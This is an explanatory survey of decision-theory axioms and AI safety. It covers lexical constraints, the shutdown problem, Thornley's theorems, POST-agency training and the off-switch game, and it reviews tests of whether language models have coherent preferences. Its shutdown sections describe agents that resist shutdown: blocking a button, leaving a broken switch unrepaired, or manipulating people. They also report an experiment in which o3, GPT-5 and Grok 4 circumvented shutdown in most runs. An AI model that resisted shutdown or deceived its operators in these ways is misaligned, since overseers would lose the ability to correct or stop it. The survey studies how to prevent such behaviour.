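Gustafsson describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and prefers either to sudden death, but won't accept any chance of death for the sake of the second bar. This violates continuity. Bales uses an argument of Gustafsson's to work out what such an agent would pay:

1. The agent prefers two bars (A) to one bar (B), and one bar to death (C).
2. It prefers one bar to any gamble that gives two bars with probability p and death otherwise, however close p is to 1.
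3. Two bars less a penny (A⁻) is worse than two bars, but still better than one.
4. Since A⁻ is better than one bar, and one bar is better than every such gamble, A⁻ is better than every such gamble.

In symbols, A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B ≻ pA + (1 − p)C for every p between 0 and 1, where ≻ means "is preferred to".

Suppose the agent holds a gamble with a 10% chance of death and two bars otherwise. By step 4, it will pay a penny to swap the gamble for two bars, and it will pay the same penny if the chance of death is 1%, 0.01%, or one in a trillion. An agent that maximizes expected utility would pay less as the risk fell. If it would pay at most a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk, it would pay only about a hundredth of a penny to remove a risk of one in 100 million. Bales calls the fixed price "quasi-exploitation".

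The man who paid three pence to get his own mug back was worse off whatever happened, but the agent that pays a penny to remove a 0.01% chance of death does not take a sure loss. It is a penny worse off in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, and in the other case it is alive instead of dead, so paying is not a dominated strategy. To condemn paying, Gustafsson needs a further principle, which forbids giving up a fixed amount for an arbitrarily small chance of any benefit. He finds this principle compelling, but concedes that it may be less plausible than the ban on sure losses, and that paying could be justified if one outcome really is infinitely worse than another.

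Gustafsson mentions a rule called Stochastic Leximin, which picks the option with the smallest chance of the worst outcome, breaks ties by the chance of the second-worst outcome, and so on. If the agent can rank all the outcomes consistently, this rule satisfies the other three axioms but violates continuity, and no series of trades, however clever, can force a sure loss on an agent that follows it.

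Advanced AI might still avoid quasi-exploitation for some other reason, but Bales doubts that it must. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might count suffering in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It would then regard the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad and accept a fixed loss to reduce the chance of it by any amount. A swindler could offer such an AI infinite value in return for £100. But the AI would have to consider whether giving £100 to a probable liar was the best way to pursue infinite value, and it probably wouldn't be.

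### A price for every constraint

Continuity matters in arguments about AI risk because it implies that an agent will accept some risk of breaking any constraint in return for a large enough gain. Suppose a developer wants an AI that never deceives its operators. If the AI satisfies all four axioms, deception has some finite utility, say −10,000, on a scale where a unit of useful work counts as 1. The AI will then accept a 1% chance of deceiving someone in return for anything over 100 units of work. Raising the penalty to a million only raises that threshold to 10,000 units.

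Whether the AI would choose an action that is certain to deceive someone depends on how much it can gain. If the value of its work has no upper limit, a large enough job will outweigh any penalty for deception. If the limit is 1,000 units and the penalty is a million, it will never choose certain deception, but it will accept a chance of almost 0.1% of deceiving someone in order to gain the full 1,000 units. Continuity therefore rules out an agent that refuses even the smallest risk of doing a particular thing, whatever the gain.

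Without continuity, an agent can refuse any trade that makes an unsafe outcome more likely, because its utilities can be lists of numbers compared in order, as in Hausner's theorem. Philosophers call this a lexical ranking. Shakerinava and colleagues give an unsafe outcome the pair (−1, 0) and a safe outcome the pair (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, so the agent compares the chances of the unsafe outcome first. They contrast this ranking with two common alternatives, a penalty for risk and an upper limit on risk. In their example, an agent must reach a target on the far side of an unsafe region, and it goes around the region with a lexical ranking but cuts through part of it to save distance with a penalty.

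The methods also give different answers for an AI with three ways of doing a job:

| Plan | Chance of deceiving someone | Units of work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 150 |
| Reckless | 20% | 500 |

With a penalty of 1,000, the slow, ordinary and reckless plans score 100, 149 and 300, so the AI chooses the reckless plan. With a penalty of 10,000, they score 100, 140 and −1,500, so it chooses the ordinary plan, as it would under a 1% limit on risk. But if the reckless plan produced 3,000 units of work, it would score 1,000 and the AI would choose it again. With a lexical ranking, the AI chooses the slow plan however much work the others produce.

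Planning without continuity can still use the usual mathematics. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with suitable discounting, every finite problem of this kind has a single policy that is optimal from every starting state, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. If the problem instead sets an upper limit on risk, the best policy may depend on where the agent starts and may require it to choose at random.

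Bales suggests that researchers could drop continuity, though he worries that the resulting model would predict too little about how an AI will behave. They could also keep it as a simplifying assumption, which is reasonable for many purposes. But the assumption can't be used to show that an AI would break any rule for a large enough gain, because it already excludes an AI that would refuse every risk of breaking a rule.

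Some people who think about catastrophe reject the continuity axiom for themselves. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, notes that the axiom conflicts with Bostrom's rule to maximize the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. A planner following this rule would not accept any added risk of extinction to give one person an extra minute of happy life, or even to achieve a much larger gain.

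### When tiny risks decide everything

Lexical rankings have a serious drawback. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, considers a person whose friend has a headache. Driving to the pharmacy for painkillers carries a tiny chance of killing someone, say one in 100 million. If a death has the utility (−1, 0) and a headache (0, −1), driving scores (−0.00000001, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1). The second numbers count only when the first are equal, so the person must stay at home, even if a million friends have headaches. Since almost any action slightly changes the chance that someone dies, the second number would hardly ever matter.

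Such a ranking could even make an AI more dangerous. If its first priority were to minimize the chance that anyone dies, it would have a reason to take control of roads, hospitals and armies whenever doing so lowered that chance, however slightly.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, finds a problem with each of the three ways to apply an absolute rule under risk. If the rule forbids any chance of a violation, it forbids almost everything. If it applies only when a violation is certain, it hardly ever applies. If it applies above some threshold, it can allow each of two actions but forbid doing both. With a threshold of 1%, for example, an AI may take either of two independent actions that each carry a 0.6% risk, but not both, because the risk of at least one violation would then be about 1.2%. An AI that considers only one action at a time could take 10,000 independent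 actions that each carry a 0.01% risk, and the chance of at least one violation would be about 63%.

Smith also uses a threshold, ignoring any outcome whose probability is below it. A threshold of one in 50 million permits the drive to the pharmacy. But he warns that a threshold makes the theory unstable. Suppose there are 100 million pills, one poisoned and the rest painkillers. The chance of handing over the poisoned pill is below the threshold, so one may ignore it and give the friend a pill. But if the modeller lists each pill as a separate outcome, every outcome has a probability of one in 100 million, and one must ignore the painkillers as well. As with the shelves in the cupboard, the result depends on how the modeller divides up the outcomes. Smith's solution is to ignore abnormal risks instead of merely improbable ones.

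Accepting continuity only for minor harms is also harder than it looks. Stefánsson imagines outcomes ranked in small steps from excellent to catastrophic, and an agent willing to gamble between neighboring steps. Suppose the agent will also accept a slightly worse bad outcome in exchange for better odds. By repeating this exchange, it reaches a gamble that risks the catastrophe for a tiny improvement. To avoid this, the agent needs a boundary below which no improvement in the odds makes a bad outcome worth risking. For example, an AI that would never deceive anyone would need such a boundary somewhere between rounding a number and telling a lie.

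Developers nevertheless use some absolute rules. Anthropic included "hard constraints" in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. These rules list a few high-stakes things that Claude should never do. Anthropic wrote that such rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in unexpected situations or when a model follows them too rigidly.

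A rule about an AI's own behavior avoids part of the problem with the pharmacy, because it doesn't require the AI to prevent every death in the world. Huemer discusses a similar rule for people, which forbids only intentional harm, and replies that people can't be completely certain even of their own intentions. An AI may also be unsure what it is doing. If asked to repair a program, it can't be certain that the program isn't part of an attack, so in practice it still needs some threshold.

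### Whether consistency is worth the trouble

Even where a money pump exists, an AI might remain vulnerable to it. Bales points out that companies face ruthless competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles like the one Drexler described for three programs. Democracies compete with other states, but successive governments may prefer X to Y, then Y to Z, then Z to X. Either these cycles do little harm or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. Bales also cites evidence that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, perhaps because people have more complex preferences, which are harder to keep consistent.

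He presents these comparisons as suggestive only. Boards and governments have to combine the views of people who disagree, whereas developers can retrain a single AI. Still, the comparisons show that an organization can succeed without being fully consistent.

His main argument weighs the benefits of consistency against its drawbacks. A weakness does no harm unless something takes advantage of it. A trader can exploit an AI's cyclic preferences about a rare mineral only if the trader knows about them, wants to exploit them and has access to the mineral. Consistency also gives no protection against the usual kinds of exploitation, as when employers use economic power, fraudsters use false information or states threaten war. A trader who can't use a money pump on an AI can try one of these methods instead.

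Effort spent on making an AI consistent could instead go towards, for example, teaching it about the stock market so that better-informed investors can't take its money. Full consistency may also require an impossible amount of computation. An AI that designs its own successor may even have a reason to keep its cyclic preferences. Suppose it prefers a pen to a mug, a scarf to the pen and the mug to the scarf. It could remove the cycle by building a successor that prefers the scarf to the mug. But the successor would then pay to swap a mug for a scarf, which the original AI would see as paying for something worse.

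Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full consistency probably outweigh the benefits. He is left with the weaker claim that this pressure will bring advanced AI closer to maximizing expected utility, though he doesn't specify how close. To make predictions, he suggests studying current training methods and using several models, including game theory, alongside expected utility.

The best case for expecting strong pressure is that developers work to make their systems competent, customers and companies keep the better ones, and AI increasingly helps to improve AI. All of this can remove waste of any kind, even when no trader is trying to exploit it, as in Robert's hospital budget. Exploitation may also become easier because, as Bales notes, an opponent might get access to an AI's source code. People seem to learn from such losses. Gustafsson cites a finding that they don't let others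 pump them for money indefinitely.

One reader of Bales's paper added that an AI may look like a maximizer to a less capable observer even if it isn't one. A weak chess player, for example, may have no better way to predict a stronger opponent than to expect good moves. This works in chess because both players know the goal is to win, but people may not know an advanced AI's goals.

This pressure against waste does not favor continuity, because an agent that pays a penny to avoid a tiny chance of disaster gets something it wants. Commercial pressure might favor continuity, since few customers would use an assistant that refused every task with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm. Developers therefore have a reason to train the assistant to accept small risks, but they can still choose which ones, and money pumps give them no reason to allow trade-offs against every constraint.

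## 2015 to 2026: the same assumptions in proposals for AI that accepts shutdown

Developers would like an AI to stop when people tell it to, however much it could gain by continuing. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong looked for a utility function that would make an AI do this. Corrigibility is the property of letting oneself be corrected, and Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four conditions for it. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. The four researchers found no utility function that would make an agent meet all four conditions.

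*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes an attempt to solve the problem by giving an AI two goals, an "on-goal" that it follows while the shutdown button is unpressed and an "off-goal" that it follows once someone presses it. This can give the AI a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose a factory robot expects 100 points for making parts if nobody presses the button, and 5 points for shutting down if somebody does. It gains 95 points by keeping away anyone who would press the button. If shutting down were worth 200 points, it would gain by provoking someone into pressing it.

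Armstrong proposed a correcting term, a bonus that the robot receives when someone presses the button. The bonus equals the difference in expected points between the two goals, which is 95 here. The robot now expects 100 points whether or not someone presses the button, so it has no reason to interfere.

But the bonus has to change with each of the robot's actions, so that the robot always expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button. The robot therefore plans as though nobody will press it. Suppose the button has a loose wire, and the robot could make one part in the time needed to fix it. The robot expects 99 points if it fixes the wire and 100 if it doesn't, so it leaves the wire loose, which violates the condition about repairing safety measures.

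The bonus can even give the robot a reason to cause a press. Suppose half its days are good, worth 200 points, and half are bad, worth nothing. If the robot can get someone to press the button only on bad days, every day without a press is worth 200, and the bonus raises the bad days to 200 as well. Thornley reports in *The shutdown problem* that Soares and his coauthors noted several ways such agents fail to be reliably shutdownable. Thornley adds that the bonus violates menu-independence, because it makes the value of shutting down depend on what else the robot could have done.

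### Three theorems about a shutdown button

Thornley tried to identify which assumptions cause the problem. His theorems cover a wider class of agents than the 2015 results, which covered agents that act as if maximizing expected utility. He considers an agent that can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. For example, the chance of a press might be 50% if the agent leaves the button alone, 10% if it tries to prevent a press and 90% if it tries to cause one.

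| Theorem | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First | An agent that prefers the button unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers it pressed will try to cause a press | Menu-independence; transitivity; thinking at least one step ahead; preferring a higher chance of a better result; indifference to moving probability between equally good results; no dislike of tampering for its own sake |
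| Second | If an agent has no preference between two options, any improvement to one of them creates a preference | Menu-independence; transitivity; completeness |
| Third | A patient agent will sometimes give something up now to prevent or cause a press later | Menu-independence; transitivity; completeness; caring only about how much it achieves at each step and when shutdown comes |

The first theorem doesn't assume completeness. An agent that prefers carrying on to shutting down chooses to prevent a button press, because that gives it a 90% chance of carrying on instead of 50% or 10%. But an agent with a preferential gap between carrying on and shutting down doesn't meet the condition for either half of the theorem, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

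Completeness matters in the second theorem, which suggests that a useful agent will usually have a preference about the button. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer when the lives are equally long. If it has no preference between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2, completeness implies that it is indifferent between them. Since it prefers a long life with 3 facts to a long life with 2, it must also prefer the long life with 3 to the short life with 3. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life. This allows indifference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs, so in at least 30 the agent has a preference and thus a reason to interfere with the button.

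The third theorem concerns how much the agent would give up to interfere. A reasonably patient agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it has no preference between shutting down today after finding 50 facts and spending tomorrow finding nothing, it will give up those 50 facts to stay on until tomorrow. Developers could make an agent less patient, but it would then neglect any work that takes time to produce results.

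The theorems imply that an agent that reliably leaves the shutdown button alone must violate at least one of their conditions, so Thornley looks for one that developers could break. An agent that couldn't think one step ahead would violate a condition, but it would be useless. Training an agent to dislike tampering with the button is more promising, though he doubts that anyone could be sure it had worked. The agent might learn not to block the button and still build a decoy, or talk people out of pressing the real one. Its dislike might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually large gain. In his first survey, Thornley found no condition that developers could clearly break with good results, and he went on to explore breaking completeness.

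### What the agent learns from a request

Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might generally prefer to carry on but prefer to stop once someone asks it to.

A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong. Suppose an AI thinks carrying on has a 0.1% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 points and will otherwise earn 100. Its expected gain is 99.9 − 10 = 89.9, so it carries on. If the request raises its estimate of the risk to 10%, it expects 90 − 1,000 = −910 and shuts down, even if it has no dislike of tampering.

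The warning works only if the AI counts the disaster as a loss. An AI that cares only about paperclips could understand the warning perfectly and ignore it. Thornley argues that full alignment, an AI that always does what people want, could be hard to achieve. Thorstad accepts that an AI may sometimes disobey, but thinks this is very different from causing an existential catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Neither the theorem nor the difficulty of full alignment establishes how likely such a catastrophe is.

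Thorstad also examines an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to shut down. Thorstad therefore hesitates to treat the experiment as strong evidence that models resist shutdown when the request and the reasons for it are clear. The results fit his account of the dog, though the task had no serious stakes.

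### An agent that doesn't compare lives of different lengths

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) develops the idea of an agent with incomplete preferences. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent. A POST-agent that wants paperclips prefers a ten-day life with 50 paperclips to a ten-day life with 40. But it has no preference between either of those lives and a twenty-day life with a million.

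Adding a million dollars to either the egg or the album would probably create a preference between them, but no improvement, however large, gives a POST-agent a preference between lives of different lengths.

Thornley defines preference by behavior, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. He thinks this makes POST easier to train than a dislike of resisting shutdown, because what counts as resisting depends on complicated human preferences. For example, manipulating a user to avoid shutdown counts as resisting, but doing good work to avoid it does not. He offers POST as a third line of defense in case full alignment and a trained dislike of resisting both fail.

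With some further conditions, POST implies what Thornley calls Neutrality+, which means that the agent maximizes expected utility but ignores the probabilities of lives of different lengths. Suppose a paperclip-maker has an even chance of a short life, in which it makes 10 paperclips, and a long one, in which it makes 100. By using up one paperclip's worth of wire, it can jam the shutdown button and raise the chance of a long life to 90%. An ordinary maximizer jams the button, because it expects 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 99 = 90 paperclips if it does and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 if it doesn't. A neutral agent compares 9 with 10 for the short life and 99 with 100 for the long one. It leaves the button alone because jamming it means fewer paperclips in both cases.

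The argument requires interfering to have at least a small downside for the agent. If jamming the button had no downside, this comparison would give the agent no reason to avoid it.

Thornley notes that a POST-agent's preferences are complete once it is in use. Every realistic action leaves some chance of a short life and some chance of a long one, so the agent never has to compare a guaranteed short life with a guaranteed long one. It behaves like a maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down. On money pumps, he repeats his 2023 reply that the agent can make a plan and stick to it.

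### Training agents to be neutral

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never chooses at random, so ordinary training may teach an agent to always choose the same length of time before shutdown. Thornley and his coauthors therefore use a reward called DReST, which is lower when an agent repeatedly chooses the same length. They also prevent the agent from seeing or remembering the lengths it chose before.

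Suppose an agent plays two rounds and chooses the length of each. It earns 1 point per round, but only 0.9 in the second if both rounds have the same length. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.9. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose each length avoids the penalty half the time, so it earns 1.95 on average. Alternating would earn 2, but the agent can't remember its previous choice, so tossing a fair coin is the best it can do.

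The researchers measure the result with two scores. For a policy that produces a life of length l with probability Pr(l),

Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) · log₂ Pr(l)

Usefulness = Σ Pr(l) · (coins expected at length l ÷ most coins possible at length l).

With two possible lengths, Neutrality is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a split of 90 to 10, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) reports the first experiments, in which simple agents trained to collect coins on small grids became both useful and neutral.

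*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks. On grids they had not seen in training, agents trained with the method scored 11% higher on Usefulness than agents trained with ordinary rewards under one learning algorithm, and 18% higher under another. Two small language models that anyone can download, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, came close to the maximum on both scores.

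Cullen and colleagues then tested the language models on an unfamiliar kind of problem, in which the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened.

| Result on the unfamiliar problems | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where influencing shutdown was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

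A perfectly neutral agent would never give something up to influence shutdown. Qwen would still do so about three times in ten if it picked its answers partly at random, as language models usually do, and almost never if it always gave its most likely answer. Another version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which covers four language models, reports that the share of answers that influenced shutdown was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than with a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower when there was little to gain. The training changed behavior in the direction the theory predicts, but the theorem describes an agent that meets its conditions exactly, and these models don't.

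### The price of neutrality

Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who decides not to pay taxes because, whether or not the authorities jail them, they will be better off having kept the money. This reasoning is wrong because it ignores the fact that paying makes jail less likely. A neutral agent similarly ignores its influence on how long it lives, which is why it doesn't jam its shutdown button.

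The same habit makes the agent miss opportunities. In one of Thorstad's examples, a game lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to delay shutdown by three more. An ordinary agent presses it because more time means more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 100, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral one averages 50.5. The neutral agent still gets the maximum Usefulness score of 1, because it collects every coin available in whichever game it plays. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.

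This drawback could matter outside such games. If running out of battery counts as shutdown, a neutral delivery robot has no reason to spend time recharging just so that it can keep working. Thorstad thinks the drawback may not be worth accepting unless there is better evidence that AI would resist shutdown when it mattered. Thornley argues that it is worth accepting because nobody can yet check whether the other defences have worked.

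### An assistant that isn't sure what people want

A more optimistic line of work starts from an AI that is designed to satisfy people but doesn't know exactly what they want. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described this situation as the off-switch game. A robot can act, switch itself off, or defer by proposing an action and letting a person approve it or switch the robot off.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) explains the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, a robot assistant, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is therefore worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, the result is 0.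 Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18 on average, so Rob asks.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person approves exactly the actions that benefit them, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot's estimates allow for both benefit and harm, even if harm is fairly unlikely. For example, if a robot estimates that a booking is equally likely to be worth any amount between −10 and 90, booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking first has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, because the person has a 90% chance of approving and the bookings they would approve are worth 45 on average.

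In this second case, asking is better by only half a point, and Neth shows how easily that advantage can disappear. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or because she is fooling herself. The value of asking becomes

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε.

If ε is more than about 1.2%, Rob does better to book without asking. In the first example, where Rob is much less sure, Alice would have to be wrong about 31% of the time for that to be true. Neth points out that for any chance of error above zero, a sufficiently confident robot won't defer.

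If Rob's confidence is justified, it may be right not to ask. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people from a robot with a badly specified goal. If that protection fails when the robot starts with the wrong beliefs about people's preferences, developers have to get those beliefs right instead, which may be as hard as specifying the goal correctly. Neth uses Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that turns the sky permanently orange. People would want a robot to ask before doing that, however sure it was that they would approve.

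Neth's other objection is that the robot may choose not to learn. The theorem resembles a result by the statistician I. J. Good, who showed that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse. Good assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid information because it could be misleading. An agent may also avoid information if it has imprecise probabilities or knows it might update incorrectly. Exact updating is intractable in general, so a real machine has reason to expect such mistakes.

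The person and the robot may also see different things. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this difference can make a robot avoid shutdown even if the person is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome. Some measures that seem sure to help can make the problem worse.

Neth concludes that the guarantee depends on strong assumptions that nobody has shown real systems will satisfy. It doesn't follow from weaker assumptions, which more systems might satisfy. None of this shows that such robots would often refuse to defer. Optimists who cite the theorem without its conditions and pessimists who say that any capable AI must resist shutdown both make the mistake of leaving out the assumptions behind their claims.

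### A model without completeness or continuity

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, try to rebuild the optimistic argument with fewer assumptions about people. "Non-Archimedean" utilities are utilities without continuity, such as the ranked lists in Hausner's theorem. In the paper's model, a person sends the robot a set of choices between options. The robot uses these choices to estimate what the person values, then acts, does nothing or defers.

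The person can make mistakes, especially when choosing between options of similar value. Suppose the robot is certain that one option is worth 10 to her and another 6, and that she picks the better one 90% of the time. Deferring is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, which is less than 10, so the robot chooses for her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty never does best by deferring to someone who makes mistakes. If the robot is uncertain, deferring may or may not be best. They ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 imperfect choices. Three methods that estimated uncertainty sometimes deferred, while the method that ignored it never did. They use this to answer the objection that exact updating is intractable, since even a rough estimate of uncertainty was better than none.

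Their argument about completeness concerns how developers collect data. People who rate a language model's answers usually have to pick one of two, even if they can't rank them. Suppose a shop manager cares about both making money and following the returns policy. Option A scores 8 on money and 2 on policy, and option B scores 2 and 7. If she gives money a weight of 0.6, A wins by 5.6 to 4, but if she gives it 0.4, B wins by 5 to 4.4. If she switches between these weights from day to day, her choices will reverse, and a robot will treat the reversals as mistakes. If the robot is also certain of her values, it will stop deferring to her, although she is perfectly rational.

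If the human can say that she can't rank the options, the robot can learn two utility functions, and deferring to her is never dominated. The robot still might not defer, because acting alone may not be dominated either. An uncertain robot can also still defer in some cases where the human is forced to choose. The proof supports letting people say that they can't choose, but it doesn't show that every safe AI must allow this.

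Benavoli and colleagues have the robot rank options lexically, first by whether they follow the person's instruction to stop or carry on, and then by the value of the work. Its preference about stopping therefore depends on what the person has said, as it does for Thorstad's dog. They use a ranking because a finite bonus for following instructions can be outweighed by enough work. Suppose the bonus is 10 points, and ignoring an instruction to stop lets the robot earn 4 points per task. The robot would obey with two tasks left, when disobeying earns 8 points, but not with three, when it earns 12. A bonus large enough for any number of tasks would have to be infinite, and then the robot couldn't tell a good plan from a bad one, since both would be worth infinity.

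As with the penalty for deception, a large enough finite bonus would work if the robot's possible gain from disobeying had an upper limit.

Benavoli and colleagues list many of their own simplifications. In their model, the robot exists only to satisfy one person, who has no reason to lie to it. They also assume it can always find the best option to suggest, which they call unrealistic. The person may make mistakes about the work but never about the shutdown instruction. The model also leaves out time, so it doesn't address Thornley's patient agent, which gives something up now to avoid shutdown later. If the person and the robot have different beliefs about the world, the guarantees can fail.

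In the model, the robot also chooses directly between stopping and carrying on, with no chance of failure. A real robot might mishear an instruction or have a faulty switch. Tiny risks could then determine all its choices, as in the drive to the pharmacy, and it might spend all its time checking that its microphone works. Benavoli and colleagues see the same problem with a rule against killing. They think shutdown is easier because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for it, as an airline does by having a qualified pilot ready when the autopilot switches off. They leave open how to build such a ranking into a real system.

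## Tests of whether language models satisfy the axioms

Omohundro and Yudkowsky expected machines to become more consistent as they became more capable, and Grace argued that there is at least some pressure in that direction. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) predicted the opposite in the essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He argued that acting only to maximize one utility function is a very strong constraint, which becomes harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex.

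To test this, he had one group of people rank AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and another rank them by coherence. The more intelligent an entity seemed to the first group, the less coherent it tended to seem to the second. But the survey measured people's opinions about coherence, which was loosely defined. A comment on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of later work on the theory, points out that the survey's questions about coherence combine at least two ideas. Another commenter agrees that Google is probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees. That may be true, but a company can seem incoherent simply because it does thousands of unrelated things, which doesn't violate any of the axioms.

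### Choosing from a budget

Early tests of language models used a method from economics. Suppose a shopper with $10 buys two apples and four oranges when apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, but four apples and two oranges when the prices are swapped. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8. No utility function that values extra fruit fits both choices, because each basket would have to be better than the other. Economists score such data with an index that equals 1 when there is no contradiction. Here the index is 0.8, because the contradiction disappears if we count only alternatives that cost less than 80% of the budget.

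In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), the economist Isaiah Andrews reports that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in a 2023 test of this kind, better than people in similar experiments. The choices concerned risk, time, sharing with others, and food. But each choice involved only two goods, and there were few budgets, so contradictions had fewer chances to appear. Andrews also cites a finding that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert made its choices much less consistent.

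The method can't detect preferential gaps, because the model always has to choose a basket. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) explains that the economic theory behind the method assumes completeness.

### Five hundred outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test on 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they asked about only some of them and fitted a statistical model to the answers.

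In this model, each outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time.

They then measured how closely the answers fitted the axioms:

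| Property | How they measured it | Result in more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | How confidently the model chose, averaged over many pairs | More confident |
| Transitivity | How often three outcomes formed a cycle | Fewer cycles, under 1% in the largest models |
| Expected utility | The gap between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its prizes | Smaller gap |

A model that answered by tossing coins would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, so a rate under 1% is good evidence that the answers are not random. The fitted utilities also predicted choices the researchers had left out of the fitting, more accurately for larger models. Shah's objection that any behavior fits some utility function does not apply here, because a kayak must have the same average utility in every comparison, and the model's choices could have been inconsistent with that.

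The results support the prediction that stated choices become more consistent with scale, at least for these models and questions. They are weaker evidence of what the models would do. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

### Wording and order

The most widely discussed result was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers inferred this ratio from curves fitted to many separate choices about saving people from terminal illness, and the model never made that trade itself.

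One critic reran parts of the experiment on the smaller GPT-4o-mini. When asked to choose between a person being saved from a terminal illness and receiving $30, the model chose the money 68% of the time if that option came second. Its explanation suggested that it was comparing two pieces of news, without taking into account that the person would die if it chose the money. When the critic reworded the question to make this explicit, the model chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time. Similar rewording greatly weakened the apparent preferences between nationalities and religions. One of the researchers replied that GPT-4o-mini always saved the life when they tried the original question.

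Mazeika and colleagues had tested for such effects. They translated the questions into six other languages, changed the phrasing and the labels, and inserted the questions into long software logs. The utilities remained highly correlated. But correlation only measures whether two lists rise and fall together. It would be perfect even if one wording doubled every difference between outcomes, so the exchange rates can change even when the ranking is stable.

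### What a forced choice can't reveal

Models also sometimes choose by position. GPT-4o answered "A" when offered $3,000 or a car, and answered "A" again when the two were swapped. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a sign of indifference and count it as an even split. As evidence, they show that GPT-4o consistently chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000.

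That pattern fits indifference, but it fits a preferential gap equally well, because a large enough bonus can also settle a choice between two things a person can't rank, such as the egg and the album. The statistical model can't represent the difference, because it gives every outcome a number and treats an even split as meaning that the two numbers are equal.

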